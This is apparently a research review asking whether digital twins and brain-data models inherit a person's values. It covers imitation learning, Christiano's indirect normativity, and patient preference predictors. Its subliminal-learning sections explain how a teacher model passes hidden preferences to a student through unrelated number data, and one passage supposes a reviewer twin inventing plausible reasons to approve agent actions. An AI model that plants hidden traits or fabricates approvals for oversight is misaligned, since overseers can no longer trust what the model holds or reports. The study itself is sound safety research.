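An obvious objection is that nobody systematically chooses what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often reach the same judgments about each other's goals and mistakes. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. One might be that regret usually indicates a mistake. Such assumptions easily rule out the reversed planner, but they don't settle every realistic case. A smoker who keeps promising to quit might want to quit but lack self-control, or might prefer smoking and make the promises to please their family. An AI would hide the cigarettes if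 it accepted the first explanation and buy more if it accepted the second.

### What dopamine signals can settle

Brain recordings provide evidence that behavior doesn't. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between what an animal expected and what it got. In reinforcement learning, the error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*_next − *V*_now

Here *r* is the reward received, *V*_now and *V*_next are the predicted future rewards before and after it arrives, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a tone leads a thirsty mouse to expect a reward of 0.4. It then receives a drop of water worth 1 and expects nothing more, so the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Mineault and colleagues suggest running the calculation backward. If researchers can measure the error and the predictions, they can solve for the reward:

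*r* = δ + *V*_now − γ*V*_next

This could help with the cake example. If the person's dopamine neurons fire strongly when cake arrives unexpectedly, the brain probably treats cake as a reward, which counts against the reversed explanation.

But researchers can't calculate the reward from the error alone. An error of 0.6 would also fit a reward of 0.8 and an expectation of 0.2, so they need a separate measure of what the animal expected. Dopamine neurons also differ from one another. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds, which send signals to different parts of the learning center, so averaging them would mix several rewards together.

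Rewards change over time. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but can become unpleasant once it has drunk enough. Food stays rewarding for longer, perhaps because the body can store fat. Other rewards depend on age and social situation. Researchers would therefore need to learn how each reward varies with the state of the body, but human data are limited mostly to fMRI of areas that receive dopamine signals. Mineault and colleagues note that scientists understand the rewards for food fairly well but know much less about those for affection, recognition and parental care.

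Better recordings could solve many of these problems, but dopamine recordings would still be better evidence of what trains a brain than of what the person values. Nicotine, for example, can produce a strong dopamine signal in a smoker who sincerely wants to quit. The signal helps explain why the habit persists, but treating it as a measure of what the smoker wants would be another normative assumption.

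### From innate drives to adult values

Songbirds show how much an innate reward and a learned goal can differ. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. The bird inherits the drive to copy a tutor but has to learn the song. Scientists who had fully worked out the innate reward would know that the bird will try to match its tutor, but they couldn't predict the notes without hearing the tutor sing.

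Human values depend on learning in a similar way. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes two drives that may underlie much of human kindness. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone we admire thinks well of us. Neither drive determines what a person will come to value. Byrnes imagines Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. With the same drives but different friends, Bob might have been proud of something else.

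The drives also don't fully determine whom a person cares about. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a human, but experience affects how far their sympathy extends. Someone might regard bees as little machines until their friends start caring about bees. An AI with the same drives would have no human body or childhood, and would learn at a different speed, so Byrnes warns against assuming it would behave like a person.

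Some adult values conflict with the drives they developed from. Byrnes argues that an agent with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin, since that would make them feel good. Most people have the same drive but would be horrified by this. Byrnes attributes their horror to Approval Reward, which leads people to respect others' wishes and take pride in following social norms.

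Mineault and colleagues describe a proposal that divides human values into three parts: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and the results of social and cultural evolution. Mapping the steering circuits would mainly reveal the first part, along with drives that many people would rather not have. Byrnes's list of drives includes pleasure in an enemy's suffering and a drive to pick fights, both of which Byrnes would leave out of an AI. That decision comes from values Byrnes developed as an adult rather than from the list, since both drives are on it.

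## Whether an approximation inherits its source's values

Value inheritance is the claim that a model trained to imitate a person ends up with that person's motives and moral commitments. Someone who trains such a model doesn't choose its drives, and has to hope that the person's good qualities carry over. Under Byrnes's approach, a designer could keep cruelty out of an AI by omitting the drives behind it.

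A copy can resemble its source in some ways without resembling it in others. Suppose someone trains a model on the records of a shopkeeper who refunds customers after overcharging them:

| What the copy might share | Example | Data that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinions | Says that cheating customers is wrong | The shopkeeper's answers to survey questions that weren't in the training data |
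| Choices in familiar cases | Refunds customers who have a receipt | New records of the same kinds of sale |
| Choices in new cases | Refunds a customer who could never discover the mistake | Experiments that put both the shopkeeper and the copy in unfamiliar situations |
| Motives | Refunds the money because keeping it would be unfair | Many new cases designed to separate the possible motives, plus evidence of how the copy makes its choices |

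A model can reproduce a person's opinions without reproducing their choices. Park and colleagues' models built from interviews predicted people's survey answers better than models built from demographics alone, but they were no better at predicting how people would divide real money.

### Why values might carry over

The best-known argument for inheritance is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about whole brain emulation. An artificial mind need not care about anything that people care about. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. But an emulation would probably have human desires, at least at first, so engineers could start with a mind whose motives were already decent and make it smarter. *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that Bostrom considers an emulation more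 likely to "be like us", which the reviewer qualifies with "whatever that means", because it would run the same mind on different hardware.

The argument that an emulation inherits its source's values gets weaker as the copy gets less exact. A low-fidelity emulation is a new program trained to produce similar results, so it doesn't automatically get the original's motives. Even in a real brain, fairly small physical changes can alter a person's character. Antidepressants, for example, can change how someone processes emotions while leaving most of the brain's wiring unchanged. In a trained model, a motive can carry over only if it left traces in the training data and the model learned from them.

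Mineault and colleagues give a reason to expect more from brain data than from behavior alone. They attribute people's ability to cooperate and explore safely to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, which evolution shaped so that people could take part in society. Many networks could reproduce a person's behavior, but fewer could also reproduce the brain's activity, and fewer still could do both while controlling a realistic body. The hope is that models meeting all three requirements work more like people.

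The virtual rat gives this idea some support, since its network came to resemble the movement areas of a rat's brain after learning to control a similar body. But matching a rat's movements rules out very few theories about what the rat wants.

### Defining a person by a program

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using a model of a person to define the goals an AI should have. He starts with recordings of someone's brain and defines the person as the simplest program that predicts those recordings. In the standard mathematical version of this idea, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. The definition requires data and a rule for measuring simplicity, but no understanding of the brain.

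In the rest of the proposal, as the online essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains it, the modeled person spends centuries in a simulated environment thinking about what is good, then chooses a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. The AI's goal is to maximize that score. Nobody has to run the simulation. The essay compares the utility function to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which has an exact definition but is very hard to compute. The AI would act on its best estimate of the function.

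Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, only the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

The proposal depends on the simplest program being a model of the person. A few months earlier, *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had described ways this could fail. If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program might consist of those laws and the person's location. It would predict every recording but describe a whole universe, with no separate model of the person to place in a quiet room for centuries. Or a much more powerful agent might be simulating the experiment. A program that describes this agent might also predict the recordings, and the agent could then decide what the "person" says next. These cases are exotic, but a more ordinary program could also fit all the recordings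 and then behave differently from the person in a new situation.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects on more practical grounds that every simplification in the model becomes a moral decision. Hunger can make people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but people may sympathize with the hungry partly because they have been hungry themselves. Someone also has to decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings, and for how long. These decisions would matter less if nearly everyone who thought for long enough reached the same conclusions. The essay accepts that this is possible but doesn't consider it certain enough to risk the future on. The objection applies even more strongly to existing low-fidelity emulations, which leave out hunger and most of the body because they are hard to record, though nobody has shown that they are morally irrelevant.

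### Different motives, same record

Imitation learning rewards a model for matching outputs, and different motives can produce the same outputs. Suppose the shopkeeper's records cover 1,000 overcharges. Every customer had a receipt and could have discovered the mistake. The shopkeeper refunded 950 of them and was too busy to deal with the other 50. A fair policy and a cautious policy both fit these records:

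| Situation | In the records? | Chance of a refund, fair policy | Chance of a refund, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has a receipt and complains | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| The customer has a receipt but hasn't noticed | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| The customer has no receipt and has left town | No | 95% | 5% |

Both policies have an average loss of 0.199 on the recorded choices, so training doesn't favor either one, and adding a million more sales with receipts wouldn't change that.

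Now suppose the records include one customer without a receipt, and the shopkeeper refunded the money. The loss for that choice is −log 0.95, or 0.05, under the fair policy and −log 0.05, or 3.00, under the cautious one. The refund is 19 times as likely under the fair policy, which is strong evidence for that policy. But averaged over all the choices, the cautious policy's loss rises by only about 0.003. A network with many other errors to correct might never learn the difference, and its overall accuracy would look almost the same.

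Asking the shopkeeper wouldn't help much, since someone who cares only about their reputation would also say that cheating is wrong. Brain recordings might help, because a cautious shopkeeper presumably thinks about whether the customer has a receipt, and a model that had to reproduce this activity would have to represent the receipt somehow. That is a good argument for brain data, but a fair shopkeeper might also think about the receipt, to look up the right amount.

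A preference for simple programs doesn't solve the problem either. The fair policy is simpler because it has no exception for customers without receipts, so choosing the simplest program would give the right answer for a fair shopkeeper and the wrong one for a cautious shopkeeper. An experiment could tell these two shopkeepers apart, but it couldn't rule out the reversed goals that Armstrong and Mindermann described, which fit all possible behavior.

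A model can also represent a motive without having it. A chess player who expects an attack has worked out what the opponent wants, but doesn't want the attack to succeed. Similarly, a network could predict the shopkeeper by inferring the shopkeeper's goals and calculating how to achieve them. Defenders of inheritance can reply that this makes no practical difference if the network's predictions control what it does, because it then behaves as if it had the shopkeeper's motives. This reply works only as long as the predictions are right, and they are least reliable in situations unlike the training data.

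### What the underlying model contributes

A language-model twin starts from a model that has already learned typical moral judgments. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's, though it had no information about any individual. Schröder and colleagues' own experiment with altered scenarios suggests that some of this agreement came from familiar wording. Still, any twin built on such a model will agree with nearly everyone that harming someone is worse than yelling, so it could appear to have inherited this view from the person it copies.

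To find out what came from the person, researchers have to look at the judgments on which that person is unusual. Suppose people rate eating meat at 0 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4, and a vegan rates it at −3. A twin that answers −2.5 reflects something about the vegan. One that answers 0 doesn't, even if it matches the vegan on hundreds of scenarios where everyone agrees.

The model's training can also push twins in a particular direction, which is probably why Peng and colleagues found twins more trusting than the people they copied. If the twin of a kind person behaves kindly, the kindness could come from the person or from the model's training. One could check by building a twin of an unkind person on the same model. If both twins would return a lost wallet, returning it isn't evidence that a twin inherited its source's values.

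A more faithful copy would have the opposite problem, because it would also inherit the person's faults. Mineault and colleagues point out that people rely on mental shortcuts that others can use to manipulate them. Copying an admirable person wouldn't necessarily avoid this, and they say that even choosing Gandhi would raise difficult questions about identity and values. A copy could also develop differently from its source if it had different experiences, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. For now, the underlying model seems to be the bigger problem, because adding a person's full history made Peng and colleagues' digital twins only slightly more accurate.

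### Moral and political judgments

Peng and colleagues' studies offer some evidence that individual opinions carry over. The correlation between people and their twins was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and clearly distinguishable from chance for 97 of them. However, the correlations were weak on average and tended to be weaker in politics.

The evidence on decisions is less encouraging. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested how language models reason about moral questions in healthcare. The models reliably simulated people's responses at some stages of the thought process, but systematically differed from people on decisions with serious consequences. This fits Park and colleagues' results from economic games.

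*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes tests that could show whether a copy's opinions and choices fit together. The researchers give a language model particular values, then have it complete a 40-item questionnaire that measures ten basic values. For each item, the model rates on a six-point scale how much it resembles a fictional person. It also answers questions about donating to different causes and about everyday behavior that expresses values, and plays a game in which it trades its own earnings against a charity's. The researchers then compare how the model's values relate to its behavior with how values relate to behavior in people.

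Researchers could give people and their digital twins the same questionnaire and charity game. If a twin matched someone's questionnaire answers but not their choices in the game, it would have inherited their opinions without the behavior that normally goes with them. A match on both would be better evidence of inheritance, but not conclusive, because psychologists have written a lot about the link between generous values and generous behavior, and a language model could reproduce that link from its training data.

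### Medical preferences

Treatment decisions reveal values unusually well, because often no option is medically best and patients have to weigh a longer life against comfort or cost. When patients can't decide for themselves, relatives often have to work out what they would have wanted. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose helping relatives with a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data. They call it a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, and compare it to a "digital psychological twin". In April 2026 they were still working on a detailed prototype.

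Simpler systems give some idea of what to expect. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict preferences about resuscitation, with a best accuracy of 70.6 percent. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two treatments and had it predict others. Its accuracy was 70.5 percent in one experiment and 69.9 percent in another. In a third, accuracy rose from 53 percent with 5 example choices to 64 percent with 10, then stopped improving. Guessing would score 50 percent, so five choices gave the model almost no useful information about a patient.

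*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* appears to be an earlier account of the same work. It describes 50 synthetic cancer patients, whose answers came from data on real patients' choices. Each answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Every question involved these same four considerations, so the test covers only familiar cases. GPT-4 predicted their answers better when the treatments differed more obviously, and many patients probably agree on those questions. The scores would be more informative alongside those of a model that always predicts the more popular treatment.

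Both systems reportedly did about as well as relatives do, but it isn't clear how high a standard that is. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that relatives are no more reliable than chance. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of around 70 percent, unless guessing the majority preference would be nearly as accurate.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor can't succeed. If a patient's messages and posts reveal what they would want, relatives and doctors can read them directly. If the messages and posts don't reveal this, the model will rely on what similar people want and present the result as the patient's own view. The second case is a serious problem because a twin's answer sounds equally personal in both. But many patients will fall between the two cases, leaving indirect clues like those that Park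 and colleagues' twins picked up from interviews. Relatives may also not have time to read twenty years of messages.

A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30 percent of patients change their minds about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A digital twin that matched someone's values perfectly when it was made could therefore be wrong a year later. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project that addresses part of this problem. It uses structured scenarios to learn how the weight a person gives to longevity, comfort, independence and not burdening others changes with the circumstances.

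Testing a predictor on the patients who need it is nearly impossible. They can't say whether it is right, they may die as a result of the decision, and those who recover may no longer want what they wanted before. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors mainly on healthy people, who can answer questions about hypothetical illnesses. Where possible, researchers would also question people who are about to lose the ability to decide, and again if they recover. This could show whether a twin's values still match its source's when the source's circumstances change drastically, which ordinary surveys rarely test.

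### Changes in wording and pressure

A person with firm values gives roughly the same answer however politely someone asks, but language models often don't. Sharadin notes that a prompt's politeness, sophistication and wording can substantially change how a model performs. Earp and colleagues reply that people are also sensitive to framing, and that combining the answers to several versions of a prompt may reduce the problem.

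Long conversations and deliberate pressure are harder tests. Researchers could ask a person and their twin whether they would report a friend for fraud, spend an hour arguing with each of them, and ask again. The twin should change its answer about as much as the person does. Suppose the person's willingness to report the friend falls from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin's falls from 6 to 2. The twin matched the person's initial opinion but not how firmly the person held it. In HugAgent, the models made the opposite mistake and too often predicted that people's opinions would stay the same.

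Fine-tuning a trait into a model doesn't guarantee that the trait will be stable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Qwen to favor wolves. When its instructions began by identifying it as Qwen, as they had during training, 50.4 percent of its answers about its favorite animal mentioned wolves. Without this introduction, the figure was 12.9 percent, not far above the 8.9 percent before training. If a twin's honesty were equally fragile, a small change to its instructions could remove it.

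### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answers that contain anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it becomes more likely to name that animal as its favorite. Qwen, for example, came to favor wolves after training on such numbers.

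A teacher model can pass a love of cats to a student model through numbers, but mainly when the two start out as the same model. This weakens the case that a person's honesty could pass to an emulation through recordings that contain no moral decisions.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with the same two weights. Each model multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the results. Training then raises the teacher's first weight by 1, which gives the teacher a preference for cats. On a number task with input values of 0.2 and 1, the teacher's output is now 0.2 higher than the student's. Training the student to close this gap changes each of its weights by the gap times that weight's input value, times a step size of 1. The student's first weight rises by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and its second by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The increase in the first weight slightly strengthens the student's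 preference for cats, even though the task didn't involve cats.

In general, if Δ is the change in the teacher's weights, *x* is the input and η is the step size, the student's weights change by η(*x* · Δ)*x*. Multiplying this by Δ shows how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

η(*x* · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher. A similar result holds for small changes in large networks. But if the student had started with different weights, its first weight might have had nothing to do with cats, in which case raising it wouldn't have had the same effect.

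Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They trained many students and counted a success when a student favored the target animal more than every comparison student, none of which had learned from a biased teacher. The last column shows the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal among the successes:

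| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All but the last row come from Pythia, a family of small models. In another family, OLMo, the typical increase was 9.6 points for identical models and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for all the others, whether or not they shared starting weights. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is much stronger between identical models.

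Other experiments in which the teacher and student were different models found weak transfer or none. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent. The Llama student had not named cats in any of 1,000 answers before training, so some transfer had occurred. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

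Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of small adapters like Centaur's. Tang and colleagues still found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

A brain and an artificial network differ far more than Qwen and Llama do. They share no starting weights, and no synapse corresponds to a particular weight. The mathematical argument therefore gives no reason to expect a network trained on brain recordings to drift toward the person's values. If the values do carry over, the recordings must contain information about them in a form the network can use.

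Some of Tang and colleagues' other results suggest what that might require. In one set of experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next word, which is closer to learning from a detailed brain recording. Transfer needed less training this way, but it fell sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the words the student learned from. Most of the preference had apparently passed through words related to it. By analogy, an hour of recordings made while someone makes moral decisions may help transfer that person's values more than many hours of recordings made while they watch television.

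Subliminal learning may also be weaker evidence about values than it seems. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the earlier experiments on preferences all used teachers that favored something, such as owls. A student that says "owl" might have acquired the teacher's liking for owls, or it might just be more likely to mention owls, whether or not it likes them. One way to tell would be to use a teacher that hates owls and see whether its student avoids them.

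The effect is more of a concern for twins fine-tuned on text from a language model, such as AI-written summaries of a person's interviews. If the same model wrote the summaries and serves as the twin's base, the twin could pick up the model's traits along with the person's. An easy precaution would be to use the person's own words instead of the summaries.

### Models trained on neural data

Apparently nobody has tested whether a model trained on someone's brain recordings shares that person's values. Most of these models can't be tested this way. TRIBE v2 can predict how a brain will respond to a film about a robbery, but it can't output a judgment about whether the robbery was wrong or a choice about what to do in that situation. Karpov and colleagues tested models tuned on brain scans with moral questions and found no consistent benefit. But the correct answers came from people other than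 those scanned, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that the models had become more like the people in the scanner.

Many projects also combine recordings from several brains, as *WBE and DRL* recommends, so the model has no single person whose values it could inherit. At best, it might acquire motives that nearly everyone has, including some its makers wouldn't want.

To test inheritance directly, researchers could scan two people who often disagree while they consider the same moral dilemmas. They would fine-tune two copies of one language model, each on one person's scans, and have both copies predict both people's choices in new dilemmas. Suppose the first copy correctly predicts 70 percent of the first person's choices and 62 percent of the second's, while the second copy correctly predicts 63 percent of the first person's and 69 percent of the second's. Each copy is better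 at predicting its own source, by an average of 7 points. Since the copies differ only in the scans they were trained on, the scans must have contributed something specific to each person. If both copies predicted each person equally well, the scans would have contributed nothing individual.

Even a 7-point advantage might reflect habits or opinions instead of motives. To tell these apart, some of the new dilemmas would have to be like the one about the shopkeeper and the customer without a receipt, with real money at stake and no apparent way for anyone to find out what the person chose.

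## What these methods would add to AI safety

Even if a model trained on someone's brain scans passed a test like that, an AI developer would want to know what the scans had added. Ordinary language models have already learned from the writing of millions of people, including their arguments about right and wrong. In the comments on the 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes calls these models "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know". A model built from one person's records or brain activity has to offer something that ordinary language models don't.

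### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes has also argued that brain data would add little to advanced AI, regardless of how deep learning turns out. He was replying to a proposal to record a great deal of someone's brain activity and behavior, train a network to predict what comes next, and let it run on its own predictions. The proposal's supporters expected this to work sooner than AI built without brain data, because training a network to copy a trained one is easier than training it from scratch.

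Byrnes replied that brain data might speed up training a little if deep learning can scale to general intelligence. But engineers will use YouTube videos instead, because they have something like 100,000 years of them, while brain recordings are scarce and expensive. If deep learning can't scale that far, he argued, the networks are the wrong kind of algorithm, and training them to predict brain activity as well won't fix them.

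Mineault and colleagues' count supports Byrnes's point about scarcity. They found 100,000 hours of recordings in public archives, which is about 11 years, or roughly one nine-thousandth of the video. AI systems have also become far more capable without brain data, so the case in which deep learning does scale now looks more relevant.

However, the dilemma is mainly about building capable AI. Someone interested in safety might want brain data only to change how an already capable model behaves, and a small dataset can do that. Developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant using a tiny fraction as much data as pretraining takes. A few thousand hours of brain recordings could also change a model's behavior, if they contained information that text doesn't.

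Brain recordings might contain signals that behavior doesn't reveal, such as a doubt that a person never mentions. So far, researchers have mostly decoded things that people could have told them. Brain data might also improve how models generalize. Mineault and colleagues expect fine-tuning on it to help with robustness (coping with unexpected inputs) and specification (getting AI to do what people mean and not just what they say). The evidence on robustness comes mostly from image classifiers that had no other defense, and the one attempt to improve models' moral judgments produced no consistent benefit.

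Another reply is that the research would help neuroscience and medicine whatever happens in AI. Schons began studying brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Schons is now less sure of that motive because AI is developing so fast, but still sees great value in running some experiments on a model before trying them on living subjects. Zanichelli and colleagues mention clinicians who hope to test psychiatric and neurological treatments this way. These benefits are a good reason to fund better brain models, but they have little to do with AI safety, and low-fidelity models predict a drug's effects poorly.

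### Simulated users

The least demanding safety use is to test AI systems on simulated people. A developer may want to know whether a new chatbot gives vulnerable users dangerous advice, but can't ethically find out by exposing thousands of them to it. Simulated users have to differ from one another as much as real people do and react realistically to a system nobody has used before, but they don't have to match particular individuals.

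Variation matters because the worst harms often affect few people. Suppose susceptibility to a bad financial tip follows a bell curve, and the most susceptible 2 percent of people would act on it. They are at least 2.05 standard deviations above the average. Now suppose the simulated users have the right average but vary only 63 percent as much as people, like the prompted twins in Peng and colleagues' studies. For them, the same threshold is 3.26 standard deviations above the average:

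| Users | Number out of 10,000 who act on the tip |
|---|---|
| Real people | 200 |
| Simulated users with 63% of the human spread | 6 |
| Simulated users with 93% of the human spread | 136 |

The last row uses the spread that Peng and colleagues' twins reached after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the twins worse copies of individuals, which matters much less here, but it also made their average answers less accurate. The table doesn't include that loss of accuracy, which could easily cancel the benefit.

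Simulated users are therefore better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If one of them receives dangerous advice, the developer can read the conversation and fix the chatbot. If none does, the simulated users may be too sensible to elicit it. The risk of missing a problem is greater when the same language model plays the user and runs the chatbot, since the two are likely to have the same blind spots.

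### Standing in for a person's judgment

AI agents can take far more actions than people have time to review. A twin of a trusted reviewer could check all of them and flag the ones the reviewer would want to see. Overall accuracy is almost irrelevant to this task. If the reviewer would block 10 actions out of 10,000, a twin that approves everything agrees with the reviewer 99.9 percent of the time but misses all 10.

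A useful test would include many actions that the reviewer would block, especially ones that an ordinary language model would allow. A twin is unnecessary where the ordinary model would make the same decision. Existing twins do poorly on this kind of test because they capture only a small part of what makes a person's answers differ from everyone else's.

Zanichelli and colleagues also describe how a language model trained on someone's diary will probably make up an answer when asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. A reviewer's twin might similarly invent a reason for approving an action, and the reason would sound just like the reviewer.

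A more ambitious idea is to have copies of people think through hard problems. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion among the researcher davidad, Anders Sandberg and others, considers scanning the brains of AI safety researchers and running the copies faster than real time. That plan requires full emulations. To do the same work, a low-fidelity copy would have to stay faithful to its source until the work was finished.

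Commenters on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* tried to guess how long each copy would need to stay accurate if a large organization of copies divided up a problem. One gave a more than 20 percent chance that copies accurate for six months could avert an AI catastrophe within five years. Another doubted that 30 minutes would be enough, but thought 5 or 10 hours might conceivably be and a month probably would be. Copies that last 30 seconds would fail because they couldn't tell good work from bad, so they would either accept serious mistakes or reject almost everything.

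The numbers in this example are guesses, but they show how reliable a copy would have to be to do long pieces of work. If a copy has a 1 percent chance each hour of departing seriously from its source's judgment, it has a 90 percent chance of getting through 10 hours of work without doing so, but only a 20 percent chance of getting through a month of 160 working hours. To reach 90 percent for the month, the hourly risk would have to fall to about 1 in 1,500. Nobody has measured this rate for a language-model twin, and most studies test twins on separate questions rather than long pieces of work.

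### An alternative to other advanced AI

Some proponents hope that a humanlike system could replace more dangerous AI. According to Rao, the organizers of the 2024 Berkeley workshop wanted to know whether neurotechnology could advance fast enough to produce human-aligned software minds before unaligned general AI exists. This use requires the most accuracy, because the system would need a decent person's motives and would have to keep them as it learned and gained abilities and power that no person has had.

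Byrnes points out that the safety argument for whole brain emulation is simple, because an exact copy of a trustworthy friend is also trustworthy. A model trained to imitate the friend needs a separate argument about what it will do in situations unlike its training data. Byrnes adds that human motivation depends heavily on pain, hunger, hormones and other signals from the body, which the brain processes largely in deep regions that are hard to record. Training might fill in some of what the recordings miss, as it did for language models that learned only from text.

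*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning, because it is much easier to train a network to be useful than to train it to be humanlike or good. Such an emulation might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its own, inhuman ways of learning take over. The objection applies even more strongly to a low-fidelity emulation, in which machine learning supplies the entire mechanism.

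### Timelines

Full emulation is probably decades away. These are Schons's estimates from 2026:

| Brain | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's | About $100 million | In 3 to 8 years |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation would be generic, because it would combine data from many brains. The closest attempt so far was a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion simplified neurons. It used 14,000 graphics processors and ran 120 times slower than real time. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan.

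AI is improving much faster than brain recording. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled human, and counts tasks that a model completes half the time. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year and about 40-fold in 1.6 years, which is how long the number of neurons scientists can image takes to double. Electrode recordings, the kind available for humans, improve even more slowly. Neurons and task lengths aren't directly comparable, and neither trend has to continue, but brain recording would have to speed up enormously to keep pace.

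AI could provide some of it. In the discussion of davidad's plan, participants note that AI already helps trace neurons in brain images faster, but they expect the slowest steps to be building equipment, running experiments, and working out what a failed model is missing.

Language-model twins avoid this problem because they already exist and can improve whenever the underlying models do. But they can't be built before the AI they are supposed to replace, because a more capable twin needs a more capable language model, which will be available on its own.

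### The case against emulation

A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, makes the most detailed case that emulation would come too late and cost too much to help. Its author thinks general AI will probably arrive within 5 to 10 years. Even with superintelligent AI, a human emulation would then take at least six months, and more likely over a year, because it takes time to grow neurons for experiments and scan brains.

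The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. These figures are rough, and the author notes that Claude mostly wrote the appendices with the detailed calculations.

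Distilling the emulation into a smaller network could reduce the compute needed to run it. The author thinks this might work for a few seconds of behavior but doubts that it would capture how someone's beliefs change over months. Collecting the training data could also mean putting a simulated person through years of experience. Purpose-built AI would still outcompete a distilled emulation, because a faithful copy of human thinking also copies its inefficiencies. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin (2026) similarly expects no economic demand for simulated brains, since current AI already matches the uploads of science fiction at many of their jobs.

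A distilled emulation would closely resemble a low-fidelity one, except that its training data would come from a simulated brain instead of a real person. But only some of the memo's arguments carry over:

| Argument against full emulation | Language-model twins | Models trained on brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| It will arrive after general AI | Doesn't apply | Probably applies to any that can reason |
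| It will cost far too much to run | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, though the data is expensive |
| The scan will kill the person | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| It can't compete with purpose-built AI | Applies | Applies |
| Small errors could change its character | Applies more strongly | Applies more strongly |
| Surveys and language models already reveal human values | Applies, since twins are made from them | Applies unless the recordings add something |

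The twin of Igor Kiriluk costs $110 to $120 a month to run, which would pay for about ten seconds of the memo's emulation. The low cost doesn't make a twin competitive, though. A faithful twin has the person's limits, and training them away makes it less like the person and more like any other AI. That leaves jobs that depend on the resemblance, such as representing someone's wishes or reacting as a typical user would.

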